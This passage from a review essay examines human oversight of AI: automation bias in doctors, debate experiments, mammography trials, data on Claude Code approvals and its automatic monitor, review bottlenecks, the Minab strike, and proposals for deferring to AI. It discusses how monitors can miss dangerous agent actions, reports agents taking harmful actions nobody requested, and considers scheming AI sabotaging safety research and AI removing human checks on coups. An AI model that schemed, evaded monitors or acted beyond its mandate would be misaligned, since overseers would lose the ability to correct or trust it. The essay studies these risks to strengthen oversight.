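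*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes two experiments. In the first, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% when the suggestion was correct to 20% when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In the second, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of them alone and 39% with the AI. Both experiments included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so they show that these errors can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in practice.

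Training may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a language model gave them advice with deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

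People also reject AI advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on a task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. They switched to a wrong answer in only 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Participants answered before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit code, cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance.

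Sánchez reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers didn't measure why access to GPT-4 helped so little. These doctors, too, may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions.

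Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore prevent some errors while causing others. Reviewers need a way to tell good advice from bad. Explanations can provide one, but according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem.

### Debate and other aids for human judges

Debate is an attempt to make checking easier. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a person who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it once the opposing AI points it out.

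Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. They balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, taking three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single copy argued for one answer, which was as likely to be wrong as right, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

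The debate group had only about 90 judges and started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its final score isn't clearly better than chance. Voting helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined the answers of small groups and gave confident judges more weight.

The paper's title is a little misleading about AI judges. The five commercial models tested were about 85% accurate or better before any debate, unless they had been instructed to hold a false belief. Debate could improve their accuracy less because they already got most answers right. Replacing the human judges with one of these models would have improved accuracy much more than the debate did. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study that included claims about COVID-19, also found that AI judges were more accurate than people after a debate (78.5% versus 70.1%).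 But the models may have learned these facts in training, an advantage that would disappear on a question nobody has answered yet, such as whether a new model is hiding something.

Most AI advice is right more than half the time, so accepting all of it is a good strategy that a reviewer may find hard to improve on. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language with help from an older OpenAI model. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to it, so they would have done better to accept its first answer every time.

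Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the rest on questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall, and they were less inclined to follow the model in general. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer even though the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of them, the person exposed contradictions by questioning the model in different ways, or pieced the answer together from its replies. In another 20, the model simply changed its answer. Questioning the model can work, but a company that counts every corrected answer as a human success will overestimate its reviewers.

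### Breast screening: a division of labour that worked

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the final results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

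| Result | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Cancers that appeared within the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, and that reduction could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced after those two years, or in some cases never. The trial didn't measure deaths.

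This arrangement differed in several ways from those that failed. The radiology AI pointed to a spot on an image, which a radiologist can check in seconds, whereas GPT-4 offered a whole diagnosis, which takes almost as much thought to check as to make. The radiology AI's risk ratings were informative enough to direct the second radiologist's time to where it was most useful, while GPT-5-mini's confidence on the deception items was uninformative. The radiologists were also specialists in the task.

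The trial showed that AI improved the radiologists' work. Because no group was screened by AI alone, it can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI's work. The result is therefore compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that AI usually helps people, but that people and AI together may still do worse than AI alone.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, compares radiologists with an AI working alone on 249,402 past screenings. The researchers set the AI to clear healthy women about as often as the first radiologist had. It found almost as many cancers as the radiologists did (1,273 versus 1,291). It caught 117 cancers that the original screening had missed, compared with 39 for the first radiologists, but it also missed some that the screening had found. Because each finds cancers that the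 other misses, the two together could find more than either alone.

Another trial used this difference more directly. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't lead them to dismiss something they had noticed. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had noticed anything. This did better than two radiologists alone.

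### When a weaker checker is worth having

A second checker adds less when both checkers tend to miss the same things, and breast screening gives a rough idea of how much less. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first radiologist found 63.7% of cancers, and two radiologists, with a third opinion when they disagreed, found 73.9%. If two such radiologists had made independent errors and either could have raised an alarm, they would have found about 87%. The actual figure was lower partly because radiologists find the same cancers hard to see, and partly because the third opinion overruled some correct alarms.

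The same applies to checking AI output. Suppose a company's agents produce 100 harmful outputs and an AI checker finds 90 of them. A second copy of the checker with the same blind spots will find none of the remaining ten. A person who finds only 30% of harmful outputs, whatever their kind, will find three of the ten, and so will add more than the copy despite being a much worse checker overall.

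This advantage depends on what the person has the power to do.

| Arrangement | Harmful outputs stopped |
|---|---|
| AI checker alone | 90 |
| AI checker and a second copy | 90 |
| AI checker and a person, either of whom can stop an output | 93 |
| AI checker, but a person must confirm each alarm | 27 |

In the last arrangement, the person recognises only 30% of the 90 outputs that the AI flagged and lets the rest through. A real reviewer would give the AI's flags some weight and do better, but this is an extreme version of what happened with the fake hotel reviews, where the weaker party had the final say. A weak checker should therefore be able to flag more outputs but not clear those already flagged. In the company's safety test from the opening case, the human reviewer could write down a verdict before seeing the AI reviewer's, and an objection from either could delay the release.

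The figure of three is probably too high, because outputs that an AI misjudges may be unusually hard for people too. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people were right on half of all items but on only about 29% of those the AI got wrong. If the person's success rate dropped by the same proportion here, they would find fewer than two of the ten. Seeing the AI's "safe" verdict first could lower the number further, as it did for the British radiologists.

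Finding those few can be expensive. If the 100 harmful outputs are scattered among 10,000 and the AI raises no false alarms, the person has to read the 9,910 that the AI passed. At a minute each, that takes 165 hours. At $60 an hour, the company pays about $3,300 for each of the three harmful outputs the person finds, plus the cost of investigating the person's false alarms. That is a low price for catching an output that could expose every customer's records, but far too high for catching a rude reply.

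The second checker could also be an AI system from another developer. Carro and colleagues tried panels of seven AI judges who discussed a debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed different models and personas. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that change could be chance, and outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A company can choose a second checker by testing each candidate on known failures that its first checker missed, since those results matter much more than the candidate's score on ordinary cases.

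A person who reads outputs independently can also help the company estimate how much its AI misses. If the person reads all 10,000 and finds 30 harmful ones, the AI will have flagged about 27 of them, which suggests that it misses roughly one in ten. A second copy of the AI would flag the same 90 outputs as the first, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the AI misses nothing. The person doesn't have to read everything, but harmful outputs are rare here, so a small sample would contain too few to be useful. The estimate will be too low if the person and the AI overlook the same kinds of harm.

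## Human oversight observed in working systems

In most experiments on human checkers, participants know that checking is their job, and they finish within a few hours. People who oversee AI at work usually have other tasks to do, and they may oversee it every day for years. Records from working systems are harder to interpret than experiments because people choose how closely to look, but these records better show what happens once checking becomes a habit.

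### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate work to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar that brought together several disciplines, including computer science, psychology and law. It sets five conditions:

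- Information: signs of trouble reach the overseer in time.
- Detection: the overseer notices those signs among everything else on the screen.
- Interpretation: the overseer understands what they mean.
- Capability: the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to step in.
- Feasibility: some available action would reduce the harm, at a cost the organisation can bear.

Oversight can fail if any one of these is missing. The framework also distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many outputs and then change the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

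Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a decision to the other. They didn't test whether organisations that meet all five conditions have fewer accidents, so the framework is more useful for finding faults in an oversight arrangement than for proving that one works.

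### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan describes something the user wants in words they can argue with, while a command may be a line of technical text that interrupts their work.

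Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one request was replaced on screen with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automatic check. Its published totals imply these results:

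| Who blocked the dangerous command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automatic check | 137 |
| Only the automatic check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automatic check caught 89%. Letting either of them block a command would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. At their usual rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the commands the check missed, but they caught six. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, people did worst on the items where their help was needed.

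Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check, contained a harmful action at the level of damage to a live system that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

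In the experiment, the information was on the screen and a single click would have stopped the command. The failure was in noticing or interpreting that information, so a second approval button would probably have helped little.

In August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for each approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. People may read requests more carefully if they see three a week instead of 300 a day, but the experiment didn't test that.

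### Stepping in while the agent works

A user can oversee an agent by approving its actions or by letting it run and interrupting when something looks wrong. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, that figure was above 40% for people who had used Claude Code at least 750 times, and the interruption rate rose with experience from 5% to about 9%.

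Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving each step to watching the work as a whole, the role that writers on oversight call "on the loop". The extra interruptions are some evidence that these users are still paying attention. But people interrupt for many reasons, such as changing their minds, and they have more to interrupt when an agent has more freedom, so we can't tell from the number of interruptions how many dangerous actions they stopped.

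A product's design also affects how involved people are. Anthropic's Economic Index compares Claude Code with the company's chat and office products. When people produced a blog post or article, the median conversation in the chat and office products took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. The requests were similar, and users delegated more in Claude Code even when the same model did the work. A developer who wants more human involvement can therefore add points where users make decisions, without waiting for a different model.

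Data on how much of an agent's work people read is much scarcer. Software automatically records a click on "approve" or "stop", but it can't easily detect whether somebody read the code first.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reports no new experiment, but applies decades of research on automation, psychology and software design to today's agents. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less the operator knows about what is going on when it fails.

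The argument is that agents produce plans, commands and messages faster than they can be read by a person who is usually trying to finish their own work. Tired users take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over months, they practise the underlying skill less and get worse at noticing errors. Developers may then treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next model. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the next model will produce more of them, and people will review them even less carefully.

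Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about tiredness, at least within one session. Anthropic also reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so they have plenty of time to form bad habits. The evidence that people lose skill over months is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But Margondai and colleagues note that the study had only 54 participants, and that other researchers have published a comment documenting problems in its analysis. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and don't document a case of it.

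They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise an action that is part of a longer plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and the higher interruption rate among experienced users may be an early sign that people are adapting.

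The most practical suggestion from Mitchell and colleagues is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's swapped command was a test of this kind. A company could run one every week and give reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss too many errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees. They also recommend that reviewers write down their own verdict before seeing the agent's, check related actions together and regularly do the work without AI. People who benefit from an approval should not be allowed to give it.

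### A possible loss of skill in colonoscopy

The best-known field evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Margondai and colleagues describe a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at several centres. After AI assistance became routine, the doctors' detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If lost skill caused the whole drop, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI.

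Critics object that the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. They add that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, so the doctors may simply have hurried. They also point out that neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

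An earlier randomised trial also found that the same type of AI didn't improve detection. This makes it less plausible that doctors came to depend on the AI, though people can rely on a tool that doesn't help them.

Research on other technologies is mixed on whether relying on them weakens people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite findings that automation leaves pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but makes them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Overseers of AI need the same mental skills. But two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and the other of 54, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

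Loss of skill is a plausible but unproven risk to oversight. It would be easy to miss because the hospital would still have the same doctor, with the same authority and equipment. A hospital or AI company can look for it by regularly having staff do some of the work unaided and recording how well they do, as long as the cases are similar each time.

### Who does the work in AI laboratories

Some AI companies publish figures on AI's role in writing their code. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share at more than 80% in May. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI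 Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). These figures are compatible, because a person can steer a change that AI writes.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% at Anthropic | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Who decided what to write, and whether anyone read it |
| 26% at Anthropic | Research and development in which Claude did most of a task from a broad request | How closely a person supervised |
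| About 88% at Google DeepMind | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | How much that person did, and whether they checked the result |

One code change can count towards both of the larger figures. If an engineer asks for a faster search function, suggests one correction and lets the AI write every line, AI wrote the code and a person steered it. None of the three figures measures how much AI-written code people review. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that, according to Google, human developers review its AI-generated code, but not how thoroughly.

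The 26% figure depends on Claude's own judgements. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it from zero (no AI) to five (AI working entirely alone). Claude "leads" at level four, and none of the work reached level five. Models from the same family could make the same mistakes about what counts as leading. METR examined confidential evidence at Anthropic and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

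Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. By 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing AI's help in building its own successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true, since AI could do a large part of the work without the laboratory progressing faster than its earlier trend.

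Anthropic also reports that its agents made over a billion decisions in August and that a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt dangerous actions or that the monitor often misses them. To find out which, Anthropic would need to plant known failures or have people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

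### When there is too much to read

Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, reports that AI has made coding so fast that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. If agents produce 1,000 changes a day and a person needs 20 minutes to review each one, the reviews take about 333 hours, which would require about 42 full-time reviewers.

If the agents' output grows tenfold, the company will need about 417 reviewers. With its current 42, it can review a sample, use AI to review everything, or slow the agents down.

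With sampling, the reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 changes. If ten of the 10,000 are harmful, the sample has a 35% chance of containing none of them. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful changes they read, the chance of finding none of the ten rises to 60%. The company can no longer stop most individual faults. Sampling is a form of systemic oversight, which works better for spotting common problems and fixing their causes.

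With AI review, an AI system reads all 10,000 changes and sends people the 200 that look most worrying. Reading those takes 67 hours, or about eight reviewers' time. The company gives up some independence, because people will never see a harmful change that the AI considers safe. To reduce that problem, the other 34 reviewers could read about 800 changes chosen at random from those the AI passed. Anthropic relies heavily on AI review for its agents' transcripts. At 20 minutes each, reading all 100,000 transcripts its system flags would take more than 800 full-time staff, while reading 50 takes about 17 hours a week.

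If the company slows down, it accepts only 1,000 changes a day. Every change gets a full review, but the company gives up 90% of what its agents could produce and may lose customers to a faster competitor. It could apply this limit only to code whose failures it can't undo, such as the code that controls who can read customer records.

If managers don't choose, the 42 reviewers will have two minutes for each change instead of 20. This is the easiest outcome to reach by accident, because the company's records will still show a human approval for every change.

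Real output may have grown more than tenfold. According to Anthropic's filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who spent an hour a day in 2024 reading a colleague's code would now need about 45 hours a day to read all of that colleague's output at the same speed. Some of the extra code may add no risk because it is tests or simple repetition, but someone has to look at it to find out.

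### The Minab school strike

Speed and volume matter even more in war. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

The strike and the deaths are established, but it is still unclear what caused them. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so there was no official public account of what part, if any, Maven played in choosing the school.

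Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether Claude had any role in this strike and said that a human makes the final decision. If that was true at Minab, a person approved the attack, so requiring human approval did not prevent it.

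Each of the reported causes would be a different failure of oversight. If the intelligence was outdated, the officer who approved the strike lacked the right information, which could happen without any AI. Even a careful officer can't see from an old record that a building's use has changed. If warnings were ignored, the information reached somebody who didn't understand it, or who lacked the authority or the will to stop the attack. Over-reliance on AI would be a failure of interpretation, similar to the automation bias that experiments have found in doctors.

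A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though officers may have spent longer on each, because many teams could have worked at once and prepared some targets well in advance. As with the code changes, an extra 20-minute check of each target would have taken 42 people one eight-hour shift, and a large military could presumably supply them. But 20 minutes might not be enough if the check required a new photograph of the site. The checkers would also need the power to delay a strike.

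The remedies also differ. Newer images would address outdated intelligence, the power to halt would help when someone raises a warning, and an analyst who hasn't seen the AI's recommendation could guard against over-reliance. A rule requiring only a person's final approval would guarantee none of these.

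## Proposals and laws that keep oversight tasks with people

Anyone who wants to reserve an oversight task for people has to say which task, and what would have to change before they stopped reserving it. Safety researchers have focused on when a company could reasonably stop checking AI's work. Governments have mostly named decisions that people must make, and seldom say when the requirement should end.

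### Safety research that people can judge, and research they can't

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that companies should try extremely hard to automate AI safety research. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful systems while safety work still depends on a small number of slow human researchers, the safety work will probably come too late. But a company can safely hand over work to AI only if somebody can judge the results, and people can do that much better for some kinds of safety research than for others.

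The easiest empirical research to judge improves a number, such as how often a model deceives its users. Other empirical research is harder to judge because somebody has to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Still, it resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record. Other researchers can test the predictions that follow from an interpretation, and experts often end up agreeing. Mathematics has a similar advantage, since people can check a proof.

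Conceptual research has no such checks. It includes working out how an AI system might become dangerous, criticising a safety plan that nobody can test yet, and deciding whether many pieces of evidence together make a case for release. People can only reason and argue about these questions, as in philosophy and politics, where disagreements can last for generations.

In the opening case, the company should expect its experts to disagree about whether the test result justifies releasing the agent, because that is partly a conceptual question.

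Carlsmith would automate as much empirical research as possible and use it to find better ways to judge conceptual work. For example, AI systems could run many experiments on which aids help people recognise a bad argument. People would keep evaluating the research in the meantime, though they could let it run and step in only when they saw a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure the research is safe and good. AI could match the best human safety researchers well before that point.

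The better reason for leaving conceptual work to people is that they couldn't easily tell if AI was doing it worse. Poor human judgement is a weaker reason, since it means people may do the work badly too. People also judge a colleague's work partly by what they know of the colleague, such as whether that person is honestly trying to get the answer right. They have much less evidence of this for an AI system, so a reviewer with a good record on human papers may do worse on AI papers.

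The main objection is that a system might be scheming, or pretending to share people's aims while working against them. A scheming system could sabotage an experiment as well as an argument, so Carlsmith's optimism about empirical research depends on detecting or preventing such sabotage. The boundary between the two kinds of research also moves, as researchers can now run experiments on forms of deceptive AI that they could once only discuss. In tests so far, people still seem to have better research judgement than AI, but a company that relies on this would have to keep repeating the tests.

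### Handing over by degrees

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, assumes that as AI improves, companies will feel pressure to let it make more decisions, even if that is unsafe, because those that check everything will fall behind their competitors.

Under full deference, AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, manage dangers from other AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. At the other extreme, a company treats its AI as a possible enemy and limits the harm it could do. Between these extremes, companies can vary how many tasks they trust AI with and how much harm they could still prevent if that trust were misplaced.

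A company can also defer to AI on only some tasks. If an AI system were trustworthy at everything except strategy, people could keep strategy until a later system was ready for it. Redwood Research wants people to keep long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth, even after full deference. It also wants AI to remain correctable by some group of people or a human-run institution.

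To justify handing this work over to AI, a company would need evidence that the AI isn't scheming and does good work on open-ended tasks that nobody can check well. Redwood Research recommends using systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because more capable ones are harder to oversee. The hope is that a good enough first system would make each successor more trustworthy, so the first wouldn't have to be perfect.

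The main objection to this plan is that people find it hard to check work on making a successor more trustworthy. Redwood Research acknowledges that nobody knows how easy it would be to build a good enough first system, and that the systems might be unable to determine whether they were trustworthy enough. It tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% if the hand-over starts well and the systems have perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. No track record supports that estimate, which leaves out the chance that the hand-over starts badly. Redwood Research also warns that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that more time would be far better.

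A proposal that safety researchers call "passing the buck" divides the hand-over differently. A company could give an AI system all the remaining safety work, or only the job of producing a better successor, which would then produce a better one in turn. It could also ask the system only for advice on whether to trust it with either job. People would decide which of these tasks to hand over, and would hand one over only if the AI was more capable than the people it replaced at everything the task involved, and at least as trustworthy. Evidence of capability could come from months of use, or from training a model without a particular year's safety research and seeing whether it rediscovers the results.

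Comparing AI with the people it would replace makes sense, since human researchers also make mistakes and try to please their colleagues. But we know much more about how people go wrong than about how AI does. An AI system could pass every test and still have a flaw nobody thought to test for. Asking the system whether to trust it is also circular, unless people have other evidence that it is honest and has good judgement.

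The proposal also warns that a company can hand over a task without deciding to. In practice, it has done so if its few reviewers still approve every result but wouldn't notice if the agents invented one.

### Reasons that better AI would not remove

These proposals treat human oversight mainly as a way to prevent mistakes, and would end much of it once AI made fewer than people. There are other reasons to keep a person involved, which would still apply.

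One is answerability, the idea that somebody should have to explain a decision to the people it affects and face consequences if the explanation isn't good enough. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier, it would seem unfair to blame the programmer, who couldn't foresee the choice, or the commander, who didn't make it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. The commander could still answer for choosing to use the weapon, but only if they understood how it was likely to behave.

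Another reason is that people have a claim to decide what AI should be for and which risks they will run. Even if a model could predict an election to the last vote, people would still hold the election, because a prediction doesn't give anyone the right to govern and voters are entitled to change their minds. People can delegate decisions about values, as they do to courts and central banks, but they need to be able to take those decisions back. If an AI system predicted their wishes perfectly but couldn't be overruled, they would have less authority than they would over a fallible official they could dismiss.

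People also check leaders' power, because leaders have always needed others to carry out their orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. Similarly, a company executive who wants to hide a dangerous test result has to worry that the engineers who ran the test will tell someone or refuse to help.

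This check often fails. Some dictators keep power for many years even though almost everyone would prefer them gone. Soldiers who disobey can also overthrow an elected government. Training AI to refuse illegal orders would help, but whoever trains the model decides what it refuses and could leave an exception for themselves.

The check also depends on how many people must cooperate. A leader who needs 10,000 soldiers has to win over thousands of people, while one who needs a single officer to approve an attack can look for an officer willing to do it. A law that reserves only the final approval for a person therefore preserves very little of this check. The argument for keeping people involved also gets stronger as AI improves, because a leader with better AI needs fewer people to cooperate.

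### Rules and declarations

Existing rules reserve quite different tasks, and several are still proposals or political promises.

| Rule | Task it keeps with people or outsiders | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseeing high-risk AI systems, and overriding or stopping them | Law, but not yet applied |
| Statements on nuclear weapons | Deciding to use them | Political commitments |
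| UN decision on autonomous weapons | Still under negotiation | Experts have two years to write a text |
| Illinois law on frontier AI | Auditing large developers | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| Manchester Compact | Keeping control of AI, and checking its developers | British proposal |

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust its answers too much, override an answer and stop the system. When a system identifies somebody remotely, for example by their face, at least two trained people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

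Gaube and colleagues explain that the article aims to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. That aim is mostly about errors, so the EU should revise the requirement if AI checkers turn out to catch more of them than people do. The two-person rule is a good candidate for regular testing. If an independent AI system caught more false matches than the second person did, the EU would have little reason to require the second person. But better AI wouldn't remove a rejected job applicant's interest in having somebody who can hear an objection and reverse the decision.

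The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Regulators could use the extra time to decide how to measure whether oversight is effective, since Article 14 doesn't set a minimum success rate.

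#### Nuclear launch decisions

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a broader 2022 statement, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision.

The difference matters because a president with only minutes to respond depends on the warning system. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false even though he couldn't be sure.

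If AI becomes better at recognising false alarms, governments will have a good reason to use it, but they still should not let it order a launch. This is because nobody can reverse a nuclear strike, the public is entitled to have someone answer for a decision that could kill millions, and officers in the chain of command can refuse an order. These commitments should therefore not lapse as AI improves. However, neither statement gives other countries a way to verify that a government is keeping its promise.

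#### Autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

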